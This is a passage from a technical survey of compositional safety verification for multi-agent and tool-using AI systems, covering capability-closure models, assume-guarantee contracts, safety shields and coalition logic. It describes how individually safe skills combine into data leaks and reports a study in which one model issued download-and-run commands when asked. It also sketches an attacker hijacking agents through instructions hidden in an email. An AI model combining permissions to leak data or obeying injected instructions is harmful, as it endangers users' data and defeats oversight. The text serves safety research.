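Spera's example of a billing agent, a service agent and a payment agent doesn't show a failure of composition, because each agent is unsafe alone. Spera presents all three as safe alone, and the billing and payment agents as unsafe together. But all three start with "classify intent" and "look up customer". The first rule gives each of them the billing data, the second the payment data, and the third the bulk export.

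The paper lists two minimal unsafe sets for this system. Its rules produce five:

- change payment method
- bulk export
- read billing, read payments
- classify intent, read payments
- classify intent, look up customer

Spera lists only the first and the third. The omissions matter because the proposed safety gate checks each session against the list, not the closure. In a sample session, the gate passes the set of "classify intent" and "look up customer", although the closure printed beside that verdict already contains both preconditions of the bulk export. Running the algorithm to the end would have caught this.

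### Three theorems that do not hold

The three-capability example refutes Spera's claim that closure has diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. On its own, u₂ adds one capability, but once u₁ is present it adds two, because u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Spera's proof treats the size of a closure as a rank function, a different quantity that does have diminishing returns.

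This also removes the support for a guarantee about planning. Spera argues that someone who adds capabilities one at a time, always taking the one with the largest immediate gain, ends up with at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose two capabilities can be added. Two of the candidates each bring one extra capability, and two others bring nothing extra alone but unlock a hundred more as a pair. The step-by-step method picks the first two and gains 4 capabilities, counting the two it picked, while the other pair would have gained 102. The telecom paper repeats the guarantee for choosing which offers to present to customers.

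A second claim is that deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. A fast algorithm is easy to give:

1. Run closure on B. It must reach something forbidden.
2. For each capability in B, remove it, run closure on the rest, and put it back. None of these runs may reach anything forbidden.

That takes |B| + 1 linear-time runs, or five for the company's set of four. If the problem were also coNP-complete, P would equal NP, which the paper does not prove.

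Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take exponential time because there can be exponentially many of them. Suppose a forbidden action needs twenty clearances, and each clearance has its own two tools, either of which can supply it. The system has only 41 rules, but every way of picking one tool per clearance is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰ sets, more than a million. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, repeats the coNP claim and also states that an algorithm can list the sets in time polynomial in the length of the list. The second statement is consistent with the example, since the list itself is exponentially long.

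The most consequential error concerns the "safe audit surface", a report on what an agent or group could come to do. It has three parts:

- permitted capabilities that are already within reach, but only through rules with joint preconditions;
- the near-miss frontier, which contains each single capability that would complete some rule without making the set unsafe;
- the k capabilities that would bring the most new permitted capabilities with them.

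Spera claims the report is complete, meaning that every capability the group could safely acquire either appears in it or can be reached from something that does. The proof assumes that the path to a new capability starts with a near miss, unless the ranking already includes it.

This fails when a capability has two missing preconditions. Suppose the Reader could write a monthly summary if it had both a calendar and a template. Neither one alone completes a rule, so neither is on the frontier, and the ranking includes them only if it is long enough. With k = 1, its only entry is "take text in", which adds two capabilities because it brings "loaded Mailer" with it, while the calendar, the template and the summary add one each. The report omits all three, although the Reader could safely acquire them. It also omits "send outside", which would complete a leak if the Reader could already take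 text in.

Correct entries can also mislead an administrator, because the frontier tests each addition separately. Two additions may each pass but together enable something forbidden, so approving every item on the frontier could make the system unsafe. Running closure on the whole proposed pool before each change avoids this and takes little computation. *Capability Safety as Datalog*, which came out in the same month as the original paper, still describes the audit surface as covering every safely acquirable capability.

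### How common joint preconditions are

Spera found at least one step with a joint precondition in 383 of 900 recorded runs (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The runs came from two public benchmarks of agents that combine several tools. The rate was about 47% in the 500 runs from ToolBench and 36.5% in the 400 runs from TaskBench.

Spera used TaskBench's human-verified dependency graphs as the correct answers. For ToolBench, Spera reports agreement between annotators with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same team applied the same labelling pipeline to both benchmarks, and replication on independent data was only planned. Because both samples consist of tasks that combine tools, the rate is weak evidence about tool use in general.

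A joint precondition does not by itself make a run dangerous. Booking a flight, for example, needs both a date and a destination. The original paper counts how often a planning program starts a step before all its preconditions are in place, which a conventional workflow planner did in 38.2% of cases. Spera later describes each of these planning mistakes as two safe sets whose union reaches something forbidden, but that is a different event, which the experiment did not measure.

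Spera's papers also give different sources for the 900 runs. The original and the telecom paper attribute them to the two public benchmarks. *Capability Safety as Datalog* presents the same 42.6% as a share of sessions in a telecom deployment with twelve capabilities. The benchmarks are more plausible, because the original paper describes them in detail and the telecom paper states that its business case contains no production measurements.

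Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate of how often safe parts combine into something dangerous in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry, ClawHub, and labelled each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They then defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. On their own, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills, 22.25% contained at least one.

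Wang and colleagues point out that this figure is too high, because their scanner looks for fixed patterns in a skill's text and code and can report a capability that the skill doesn't have. They had two language models assess each of 200 sampled flagged cases, and a person made the final decision. After weighting, about 18% of the flagged cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). With one further assumption, this comes to roughly 4% of all pairs, or 8,600 pairs in one registry that no scan of single skills could detect.

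### Whether the result is new

Logicians and security researchers will find the main theorem familiar. Spera's rules are Horn clauses, statements of the form "if p and q, then r". In 1976 van Emden and Kowalski described how to compute everything that follows from a set of such clauses. In Petri nets, a model of concurrent processes from the 1960s, a transition fires only when all its inputs are present. In security, combining two harmless permissions to get a dangerous one is a standard form of privilege escalation.

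Wang and colleagues name two closer precedents. The first concerns non-interference, the property that secret inputs have no visible effect on public outputs. McCullough showed that connecting two systems that each have this property can produce a system that lacks it. The second is the search for Android apps that leak data only in combination, including one study that covered 13 million pairs.

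Spera accepts the link to Horn clauses and claims only the first formal proof for systems of composed capabilities. *Capability Safety as Datalog* proves that the model is equivalent to the propositional part of Datalog, a database language built from such clauses. It adds that any system with joint preconditions will show the same effect. Spera argues that Petri nets require a search, whereas closure needs a single computation, and that they provide neither the theorem nor the audit surface.

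Closure does avoid the search, but only because nothing in a capability hypergraph is ever used up. Unlike a Petri net, the hypergraph can't represent an approval that is valid for only one email. Given the counterexample, the audit surface is weak support for a claim of novelty. The remaining contribution is a clear restatement of an old fact in terms that suit agents with tools, along with a fast test from the older work.

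### Sharing, order and intent

The coalition criterion pools the agents' capabilities, as if each agent could use all the others'. It can therefore give an unsafe verdict for two agents with no connection between them, as it would if the modeller wrote the single rule "open records + send outside → leak". The company's rules largely avoid this problem because they represent the channel between the two agents as capabilities. If the Mailer loses "take text in", the pool becomes safe.

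Closure also doesn't track when an agent has a capability. Suppose ordinary code turns off the Mailer's ability to send as soon as record text enters its memory. The Mailer can then never send while it holds record text, but closure still reports a leak because it treats "send outside" as permanent. Spera lists revocable capabilities, and capabilities whose meaning depends on context, among the cases the theory does not cover. A search of the joint transition system would handle this example correctly, since each state records what is true at that moment, but it would bring back the state explosion.

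These simplifications cause false alarms. A false pass is more serious, and one can occur when a group includes a guard. For example, an Inspector might delete customer data from every outgoing email, so that the Reader and the Mailer are safe with it but unsafe without it. No capability hypergraph can represent this, because its rules can require something to be present but not absent. Yet Spera proves that an agent may leave a safe group without a new check. If the company applied that result here, it could switch off the Inspector and get no warning that the group had become unsafe.

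A missing rule has the same effect, and someone has to supply the rules. Spera proposes learning them from recorded runs and estimates that about 6,600 runs of the telecom system would be enough to reach 5% error with 95% confidence. The theorem's formula gives about 415,000 runs. The estimate replaces the formula's 12⁴ term (20,736) with 288.

An agent that has a dangerous combination of skills may not use it. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) models the links between skills as dependent on the task, the session's memory, intermediate outputs and the agent's decisions, so the same two skills may combine in one session and not in another. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would use pairs of skills that together let them download and run a program. When they directly asked for this, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and ran the program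 in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

They also repeated the request with different skills installed, and agents complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, with no skills. So in this test the combination of skills did not lead the models to comply. If the rules are complete and the group has no guards, a safe verdict from closure holds whatever the model decides. An unsafe verdict shows only that the parts needed for a violation are present. For the Reader and the Mailer, it does not show whether some guarantee from the Reader, such as never passing on record text, would keep the Mailer's pass valid. An assume-guarantee contract states this kind of condition.

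## Deriving a joint guarantee from separate proofs

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component satisfies a guarantee as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption. The Mailer passed its check only in surroundings where nobody handed it anything, and nobody checked whether the Reader meets that condition. Once the company writes the condition down as the Mailer's assumption, it can check the Reader against it and combine the two results.

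### The basic rule

Suppose the company changes both agents. Ordinary code in the Reader now marks every customer record private before handing it over, and the Mailer sends out only items marked public. "Hand over" becomes two shared actions, "hand over as private" and "hand over as public". With a record open, the Reader can take "hand over as private" but never "hand over as public". The Mailer accepts either:

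| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| empty | send | empty |
| empty | hand over as private | holding private |
| empty | hand over as public | holding public |
| holding private | send | holding private |
| holding public | send | leaked |
| leaked | send | leaked |

In "holding private" the Mailer can still send ordinary email, but the record stays where it is.

If the surroundings can hand over anything, the Mailer can still leak a record. To satisfy the company's rule P, `G ¬leaked`, it needs the assumption A, "nobody ever hands over a record as public". Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, use the standard notation for such claims. In this notation, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. If M needs no assumption, "true" takes the place of A. The basic rule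 is:

```
⟨A⟩ Mailer ⟨P⟩
⟨true⟩ Reader ⟨A⟩
---------------------------
⟨true⟩ Reader ‖ Mailer ⟨P⟩
```

The company checks the two lines above the bar, and the line below it follows. The symbol ‖ stands for composition. Under assumption A, the Mailer can only be in "empty" or "holding private", and neither state is labelled "leaked". The Reader satisfies A because it has no transition for "hand over as public".

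The rule is correct because a joint run that leaked a record would contradict the Mailer's check. The Reader's check covers everything the Reader can do, including its part of such a run, so A would hold and nobody would have handed over a record as public. The Mailer's part would then be a run in which A holds and a record leaks, but the Mailer's check found that no such run exists. This argument works only if A concerns actions in which the Reader takes part, because otherwise the Reader's check could not establish A.

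The rule saves work when the assumption is much simpler than the component it describes. A monitor for A needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". If the Reader had a million states, its composition with the four-state Mailer could have four million. The separate checks would cover about a million states for the Reader and at most eight for the Mailer. When the company installs a new Reader, it has to check only that the new version satisfies A.

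Ordinary code has to set the mark, because a language model might choose the wrong one. The same is true of the "contains record" flag in the check of a single agent.

Contracts can also describe guards, which capability hypergraphs cannot. The Mailer's check might assume that an Inspector removes customer data from every email. If the company then switches the Inspector off, no agent satisfies that assumption, and the joint guarantee no longer follows.

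In longer chains, each component's guarantee becomes the assumption of the next. The first component's guarantee must hold without any assumption, and the last component's guarantee is the property the company wants.

### When two agents rely on each other

Often neither agent can manage without an assumption. Suppose the Reader decides how to mark records by consulting a list of confidential customers, which the Mailer maintains. The Mailer in turn updates the list from the marks on the items it receives. The company proves two claims:

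- If the Mailer always keeps the list correct, the Reader always marks records private.
- If the Reader always marks records private, the Mailer always keeps the list correct.

This circular argument does not prove that both agents always behave. Suppose the Mailer deletes the list at the first step and the Reader marks a record public at the same moment. Both claims are still true, because the "if" part of each is false.

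Muniraj, Abou Jaoude and Farhood (2020), in *On Using Composability Tools for Reliability Analysis of Unmanned Multi-Aircraft Systems*, faced this problem with two drones that each rely on the other. They used a theorem that requires a slightly stronger claim about each component. The component must keep its guarantee through the step at which its assumption first fails.

With this change the reasoning is sound, by induction over the steps of a run. Both agents must keep their promises at the first step, because no assumption has failed before it. If both have kept their promises up to some step, both assumptions have held so far, so both agents also keep their promises at the next step. Therefore neither agent can break its promise, whether before the other or at the same step.

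The repair works for safety properties because a violation happens at a definite step. Suppose instead that the Reader promises to hand over a summary eventually if the Mailer eventually asks for one, and the Mailer promises to ask eventually if the Reader eventually hands one over. Both agents can stay idle forever without breaking their promises at any step, so the induction doesn't rule this out.

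### Where assumptions come from

Engineers often have to find and write by hand an assumption that the Mailer needs and the Reader can satisfy. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling did this for a line of cars and a chemical plant in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). They called finding the right local properties "an art", although natural choices were available in their examples.

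A program can also learn the assumption from counterexamples. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues did this for systems without probabilities, using L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions about it. For the two office agents, the procedure would be:

1. Propose an assumption, starting with none at all.
2. Check the Mailer under that assumption. If a record leaks, the assumption is too weak, so strengthen it to exclude that run and repeat this step.
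3. Check whether the Reader satisfies the assumption. If it does, the basic rule applies and the search is over.
4. If it does not, replay the Reader's run together with the Mailer. If a record leaks, the joint system really is unsafe. Otherwise the assumption is too strong, so relax it to allow this run and return to step 2.

With no assumption, the Mailer leaks a record after "hand over as public". The learner might respond by forbidding both kinds of handover. The Reader breaks this assumption when it hands over a record as private, but a replay with the Mailer shows no leak. The learner therefore allows private handovers again, and the Reader satisfies the resulting assumption.

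With learning, nobody has to guess the assumption, but it may not be small. If the learned automaton is almost as large as the Reader, the company might as well check the joint system directly. According to *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013), researchers have since extended learning to probabilistic systems, and others generate assumptions by refining a coarse abstraction.

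### Assumptions that hold with a certain probability

An agent may keep its promise most of the time but not always. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore attach a probability to both the assumption and the guarantee:

`⟨A⟩≥0.8 device ⟨P⟩≥0.98`

In one example, a controller detects a fault and shuts down a device. It should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but it omits the warning 20% of the time. The device always powers down correctly if it receives the warning, and fails 10% of the time if it doesn't. Here A is the property that the warning comes before the shutdown signal, and P is the property that the device powers down correctly. If a system containing this device satisfies A with probability at least 0.8, it satisfies P with probability at least 0.98.

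Here A is "the warning comes before the shutdown signal" and P is "the device never fails". The controller satisfies A with probability 0.8. In the worst environment this assumption allows, the warning is missing 20% of the time, so the device fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The joint system therefore satisfies P with probability at least 0.98. Checking the whole system gives exactly the same figure.

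A weaker assumption gives a weaker bound. If the controller could guarantee a warning only 70% of the time, the bound would drop to 0.97. With no assumption, it would be 0.90, because the surroundings might never send a warning.

Larger models are harder to check because they leave many choices open. The checker searches for a single way of making those choices that satisfies A with probability at least 0.8 and also makes the device fail with probability above 0.02. If none exists, the claim holds. Ordinary probabilistic model checking handles only one probability at a time, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues turn the search into a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. It can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the device model combined with the monitors for A and P.

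They tested the method on two protocols. One is a randomized algorithm that lets several processes reach agreement by tossing shared coins in each round. The other is Zeroconf, which lets a new computer choose a network address after sending probes to check whether it is already in use. The table shows some of the results. The error is the highest probability that the processes fail to agree by the given round, or that the computer fails to get an unused address. In the last row, it is the probability that the computer isn't configured by a deadline.

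| System | Joint states | Time, whole system | Time, contracts | Error, whole system | Error bound, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 processes, 5 rounds | 671,894 | 1,347 s | 8.8 s | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Agreement, 3 processes, 3 rounds | 1,418,545 | 18,971 s | 29.6 s | 0.229092 | 0.229092 |
| Agreement, 3 processes, 4 rounds | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 471.9 s | none | 0.000623 |
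| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1,892,952 | 592.2 s | 107.6 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf, 4 probes, with deadline | 2,288,771 | 128.3 s | 430.6 s | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

For the agreement protocol, the contracts cut the time from more than five hours to half a minute without losing precision. They also produced an answer for a model with two billion states that had exhausted the computer's memory of only 2 GB. For Zeroconf with eight probes, the bound is correct but almost ten thousand times higher than the true error. It is too high to show that the error is below one in a million, although the protocol easily meets that target. In the last row the contracts were also slower, because the linear program had more than 166,000 variables.

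To find out how loose a bound is, engineers can compute a second bound on the opposite side of the true worst case. They fix the choices that were worst for the device and run the restricted device with the real controller. The full system's worst case is at least as bad as the result, so it lies between the two bounds.

The precise results for the agreement protocol depended on a rule for components that share no actions. If one component keeps its guarantee with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, the probability that at least one guarantee holds is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The chance that at least one of ten fair coins lands heads is 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 99.9%, but without assuming independence one can claim only 50%. Two agents that run on the same language model and read the same inputs may well fail together, so this rule would overstate their reliability. If every guarantee has to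 hold, the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, even without independence.

The Zeroconf proof required a circular rule because the new computer and the network rely on each other. Kwiatkowska and colleagues start with a property the network guarantees unconditionally, use it to prove a guarantee for the new computer, and then use that guarantee to prove the final property of the network. Their 2013 work extends the method to liveness properties and expected costs, such as "the sensor eventually sends a request, on average within five seconds". The extended rules require fairness, meaning that every component keeps taking steps forever.

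### Contracts for partial success

Sometimes no group of agents could satisfy every requirement. In *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, Dewes and Dimitrova (2025) score each run between 0 and 1 and require the best score that the circumstances allow.

In the example, two trucks carry goods to a building site and a faster third vehicle provides a video feed. After every call from the site, the video vehicle and at least one truck must arrive within two time steps. This shared task counts for half of the total score, and each vehicle's own task counts for one sixth. A truck gets half marks for its own task if it ever drives in bad weather, and none if it stops returning to base for two steps in a row.

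If the weather is always bad and the site always calls, the best possible score is 5/6. The group can reach it in different ways:

| Who answers the calls | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Video vehicle | Shared task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both trucks, in turn | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| truck 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| truck 2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |

The trucks have to agree on one of these divisions, since otherwise each might leave the calls to the other. A contract lists the allowed divisions for each total score and adds assumptions and guarantees about behaviour, such as "the trucks take turns". If the assumption fails, an agent has no duty under the contract. If the assumption holds and the other agents' behaviour permits an allowed division, the agent must deliver its share and keep its guarantee. If the others make every allowed division impossible, it only has to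 do as well as it can on its own task.

Dewes and Dimitrova proved that a group that satisfies such a contract always reaches the best possible score. They also proved the converse, that every group that reaches the best score satisfies some contract. The contract in that proof spells out each agent's complete behaviour, so the proof does not show that a short contract exists.

They compared the method with checking the whole system at once, with a limit of 30 minutes:

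| Example | Agents | Contracts | Recheck after changing one agent | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 s | 24 s | timeout |
| collaborative tasks | 4 | 50 s | 4 s | 34 s |
| scaled-up tasks | 6 | 156 s | 13 s | 289 s |
| helping robots | 3 | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| helping robots | 5 | 15.7 s | 3.1 s | 9.1 s |
| synchronized response | 3 | 439 s | 10 s | timeout |

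Checking the whole system was faster than using contracts for half of the examples. The contracts saved more time when one agent changed, since a recheck took at most 24 seconds. This suits a company that often updates one agent without changing the others.

But a change can also make the contract itself outdated. Suppose truck 1 gets new tyres and no longer loses marks in bad weather. If the old contract still sends truck 2 out in the rain, every agent can satisfy it while the group misses a better score that is now possible. Relaxing a requirement never invalidates an earlier pass for ordinary safety properties, but it can here because the group has to get the best possible score.

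### One shield for each agent

The methods so far check agents that already exist. A shield can also protect agents that are still learning, because it runs alongside them and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. The program that computes a shield finds the states from which safety is still achievable and allows only actions that keep the system in those states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

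Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate shield for each agent, based only on what that agent can observe. Their main example is a line of cars in which the environment controls the front car and a separate agent controls each of the others. Every second, each agent chooses to brake, coast or accelerate. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

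If each car has to keep its gap safe whatever the others do, no suitable shield exists for the cars in the middle. Such a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, even if it can observe that car. After a collision it halts and can no longer control the gap ahead.

The solution is to let each car assume, as human drivers do, that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this. The last car has no car behind it and doesn't need the assumption, so the proof can start there and move forward one car at a time. Each agent relies only on agents earlier in this order, so the argument is not circular. The cars don't need to communicate on the road because their shields already include the division of responsibilities.

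| System | One joint shield | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, gaps below 200 m | under 3% complete after 12 hours | 6.5 s |
| 3 cars, gaps below 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 s |
| 10 cars, gaps below 200 m | infeasible | 6.5 s |
| chemical plant with 10 units | infeasible | under 1 s |

All the cars have the same view of their surroundings, so Brorholt and colleagues computed one shield and gave each car a copy. Computing the shields for ten cars therefore takes no longer than for three. If every agent in a group had a different role, each would need a separate computation.

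In the chemical plant, no tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply customers must never run dry. One outside supplier cannot meet the peak demand on either of these two tanks, so each one's shield has to assume that the tanks upstream still have material. Brorholt and colleagues therefore made the local shields possible by requiring that every tank never run dry, which is stricter than the original property.

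The shields also made learning easier. Brorholt and colleagues trained the agents one at a time, in an order that fits their dependencies. With ten cars, their best result scored 26,435, where lower is better, compared with 71,871 for random driving within the shields. An unshielded group trained with MAPPO, a common learning method for multiple agents, scored 16,854 in its best run. When Brorholt and colleagues inspected that policy, they found that the cars drove very close together, risking a crash. A shield doesn't always reduce performance, though. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents scored 172, against 291 for MAPPO.

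### Safe permissions that rule out the best behaviour

A shield can keep a group of agents safe by blocking nearly everything useful. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1, and the team's reward is highest when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

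If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both are limited to 0. The group is safe, but it can never reach its best outcome. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely be allowed to choose 1. Agent 2 loses no options, because it was already limited to 0, and agent 1 gains the option that the team needs.

Brorholt and colleagues can use such promises only in a fixed order. Adalat and colleagues also allow agents to rely on each other in a circle, because they check all the promises together:

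1. Pair each state of the environment with the states of one monitor for each agent's promise.
2. Remove every combination in which somebody has already broken a promise.
3. For each remaining combination, look for a non-empty set of permitted actions for every agent, such that any mixture of permitted choices leads only to remaining combinations. If no such sets exist, remove the combination.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

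The contract passes if the starting combination remains and the promises together imply the global safety property. The agents can then choose independently from their permitted actions. Each agent must be able to work out which actions it is permitted from what it observes, or it would need messages from the others.

This check gives up much of the saving that makes compositional verification attractive, because it runs over the joint states of the environment and the monitors add further combinations. Adalat and colleagues simplify the environment to keep the check manageable, but they still reason about the whole group at once. They split up only the control of the agents at runtime, while the separate shields for the cars also split the computation.

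The program finds contracts by listing candidate promises up to a fixed length and keeping the combinations that pass. It kept 22 of 12,001 combinations for a small line of cars and 390 of 4,097 for a foraging task. During training, a selection algorithm tries different contracts and favours those that have recently brought the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the agents remain safe while they learn.

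Adalat and colleagues proved that the best safe behaviour remains available if at least one contract in the collection permits it. They don't prove that the collection contains such a contract, or that the selection algorithm will settle on it.

In three of the six environments that Adalat and colleagues tested, no set of ordinary local permissions could enforce the safety property. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An agent might step off its plate at any time, so the ordinary shield needed a stricter rule that kept the runner out of the doorways. With a contract, the two agents promise to stay on their plates until the runner finishes, so the runner can go through.

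In the environments where ordinary local shields worked, the contracts led to higher rewards, close to those of a central controller. Each result comes from three training runs. The contracts added no noticeable training time, though the measurements exclude the time needed to build the collection.

### Geometry, logic and simulation in one proof

Physical systems often have parts that are too complicated for a useful proof. Muniraj and colleagues proved what they could and simulated the rest. In their study, two fixed-wing drones pursue an intruding aircraft so that an onboard device can disable it. For six seconds, at least one drone must stay within 35 metres of the intruder, and all three aircraft must stay at least 4 metres apart.

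Each drone follows a virtual vehicle, a moving point that its planning software computes. This splits the problem into how the points move and how closely the drones follow them.

| What has to hold | How Muniraj and colleagues checked it |
|---|---|
| One virtual vehicle stays about 20 m from the intruder, the other comes no closer, and the two stay 32 m apart | Euclidean geometry |
| The assumptions of the two drones fit together without unsound circular reasoning | a proof in the temporal logic of actions, a formal language for how systems change step by step |
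| Each drone stays within 14 m of its virtual vehicle despite wind and sensor noise | Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many randomly varied flights |

The joint bounds follow from adding and subtracting these distances. With a tolerance of 0.35 metres on the 20, a drone is at most 20.35 + 14 = 34.35 metres from the intruder while its virtual vehicle tracks the intruder, which is within the 35-metre limit. Neither drone comes closer to the intruder than about 5 metres, and the two drones stay at least 32 − 14 − 14 = 4 metres apart.

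The last sum leaves no margin, so the proof would no longer guarantee separation if both drones drifted towards each other and one strayed 15 metres from its virtual vehicle. The 14-metre limit comes from simulation, and a finite number of simulated flights cannot exclude a rare gust that produces a larger error, so the whole result is only as certain as that limit. This approach still has an advantage over simulating the entire mission, because engineers know exactly which number to test and can concentrate their simulations on it.

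The geometry also assumes that the intruder flies at between 10 and 20 metres per second, climbs or descends at no more than 10 metres per second, and has a turning radius of at least 80 metres. Muniraj and colleagues took the limits on speed and acceleration from a database of small-aircraft flights, and an intruder built to escape might exceed them.

*ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework that also combines proof with simulation and quantifies the remaining uncertainty. In one example, a drone has to fly along a wall at a set distance in the wind. Contracts covered 53% of the possible starting situations without any simulation, so the framework could run all its simulations on the other 47%. After eight hours it established, with 99.9% confidence, that the drone flies correctly in at least 99.81% of cases. Ordinary simulation of the whole system reached 99.61% in the same time, so its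 upper bound on the failure rate was about twice as high.

### Assumptions that are too strong or too weak

An assumption can be so strong that it makes a check meaningless. Suppose the company assumed that nobody ever hands the Mailer anything. The Mailer would pass even if an engineer had deleted the code that reads the marks, because it would never receive a record. The basic rule exposes this mistake, since the Reader breaks the assumption the first time it hands the Mailer a record. There is no such safeguard when the assumption concerns customers, the weather or an intruding aircraft, because these are not components and nobody checks whether the assumption holds for them.

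An assumption that is too weak is easier to notice because the proof fails. If the company assumed only that the Reader marks most records private, the Mailer could still leak one that the Reader marked public. The agents may still be safe when a proof fails, however. Dewes and Dimitrova point out that a group can break an unsuitable contract and still meet its overall specification. The company then has to find out whether to change the agent or the assumption. Replaying the counterexample in the joint system, as the learning procedure does, shows whether that run causes real harm.

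The hardest case is an assumption that the Reader satisfies in the formal model but not in the actual office. The Reader's code marks customer records, but its language model might copy a customer's address into an ordinary note. The code would not treat the note as a record and might mark it public. Both proofs would still be correct, because the formal model has no action for handing over such a note. Before relying on the joint guarantee, the company needs to know that "record" in the proof covers every form in which customer data can leave the Reader.

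Even when the model is accurate, these contracts cover only what happens as long as the agents fulfil them. They do not show what a coalition of agents could bring about by coordinating their actions, whatever the other agents do. Showing that requires a logic of strategic ability, for which researchers have also developed assume-guarantee schemes.

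## What a coalition of agents can force

A contract protects the company only while its agents keep their promises. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a customer's email and takes control of both the Reader and the Mailer. The company then needs to know what these two could bring about together, even if every other agent tried to stop them. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such questions, and a model checker can answer many of them.

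### Formulas that name a coalition

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) extends CTL with formulas of the form `⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ψ`, which mean that coalition A has a strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy determines each member's next move based on the states so far.

CTL covers only the coalition of all agents and the empty coalition. `EF leaked` means that some run leaks, so all the agents together could produce a leak. `AF leaked` means that every run leaks, so a leak happens whatever the agents do. Alur and colleagues give an example of a case in between, the Gigamax, a computer whose processors share memory. Engineers had used CTL to check that a processor can always eventually read a memory cell, but that formula can be true even if the processor needs the help of all the others. `⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F read` is true only if processor a can get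 access on its own.

ATL describes a system as a game. At each step, all agents pick a move simultaneously, and the combination of moves determines the next state. The office game uses the original Reader and Mailer, without the marks for private and public records, and lets either of them wait instead of acting. "Hand over" happens only if both pick it. The company also adds a Gate that controls all outgoing email. At each step the Gate picks "release" or "hold", and an email leaves only if the Gate picks "release" in the same step that the Mailer sends it.

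Two formulas describe the balance of power:

```
⟨⟨Reader, Mailer⟩⟩ F leaked
⟨⟨Gate⟩⟩ G ¬leaked
```

The top formula means the Reader and the Mailer can force a leak. It is true in the original office and false once the Gate is added. The bottom formula means the Gate can prevent every leak, and it is true because the Gate can hold every email.

Neither the Reader nor the Mailer can force a leak alone, even without the Gate. Alur and colleagues note that this is necessary for the joint system to be safe, but not sufficient. The same is true of the two separate passes at the start.

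ATL formulas describe what agents can do, so a true formula doesn't show that an agent uses its ability. A Gate that releases every email still satisfies `⟨⟨Gate⟩⟩ G ¬leaked`, because it could have held them. The company also has to program the Gate to follow the winning strategy.

### Finding the states from which a coalition wins

When the agents can see the whole state, the algorithm works backwards from the goal. To find out whether coalition A can force `F leaked`:

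1. Start with the set W of all states labeled "leaked".
2. Look for states outside W in which A has a joint move that leads into W for every combination of moves by the other agents. Add them to W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. A can force a leak exactly if the initial state is in W.

The office has six joint states, and the Gate adds none because it has only one state of its own. In two of the six the record has already leaked. The table shows what each round adds to these two:

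| Coalition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Can force a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and Mailer, no Gate in the office | both states with a loaded Mailer | record open, Mailer empty | no record open, Mailer empty (the start) | yes |
| Reader and Mailer, against the Gate | none | | | no |
| Mailer and Gate | both states with a loaded Mailer | none | | no |
| Reader and Gate | none | | | no |
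| Reader, Mailer and Gate | both states with a loaded Mailer | record open, Mailer empty | no record open, Mailer empty (the start) | yes |

The Reader and the Mailer can't guarantee a leak without the Gate. When the Mailer has a record and tries to send it, the Gate may pick "hold", so the search stops at once. The Mailer and the Gate together can leak a record that the Mailer already has, but they can't make the Reader hand one over.

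For a goal such as `G ¬leaked`, the algorithm instead starts with all the safe states and removes those in which the coalition has no move that is sure to stay inside the set. Programs that compute shields do the same. For both kinds of goal, the algorithm can also output a winning strategy by recording the move that kept each state in the set.

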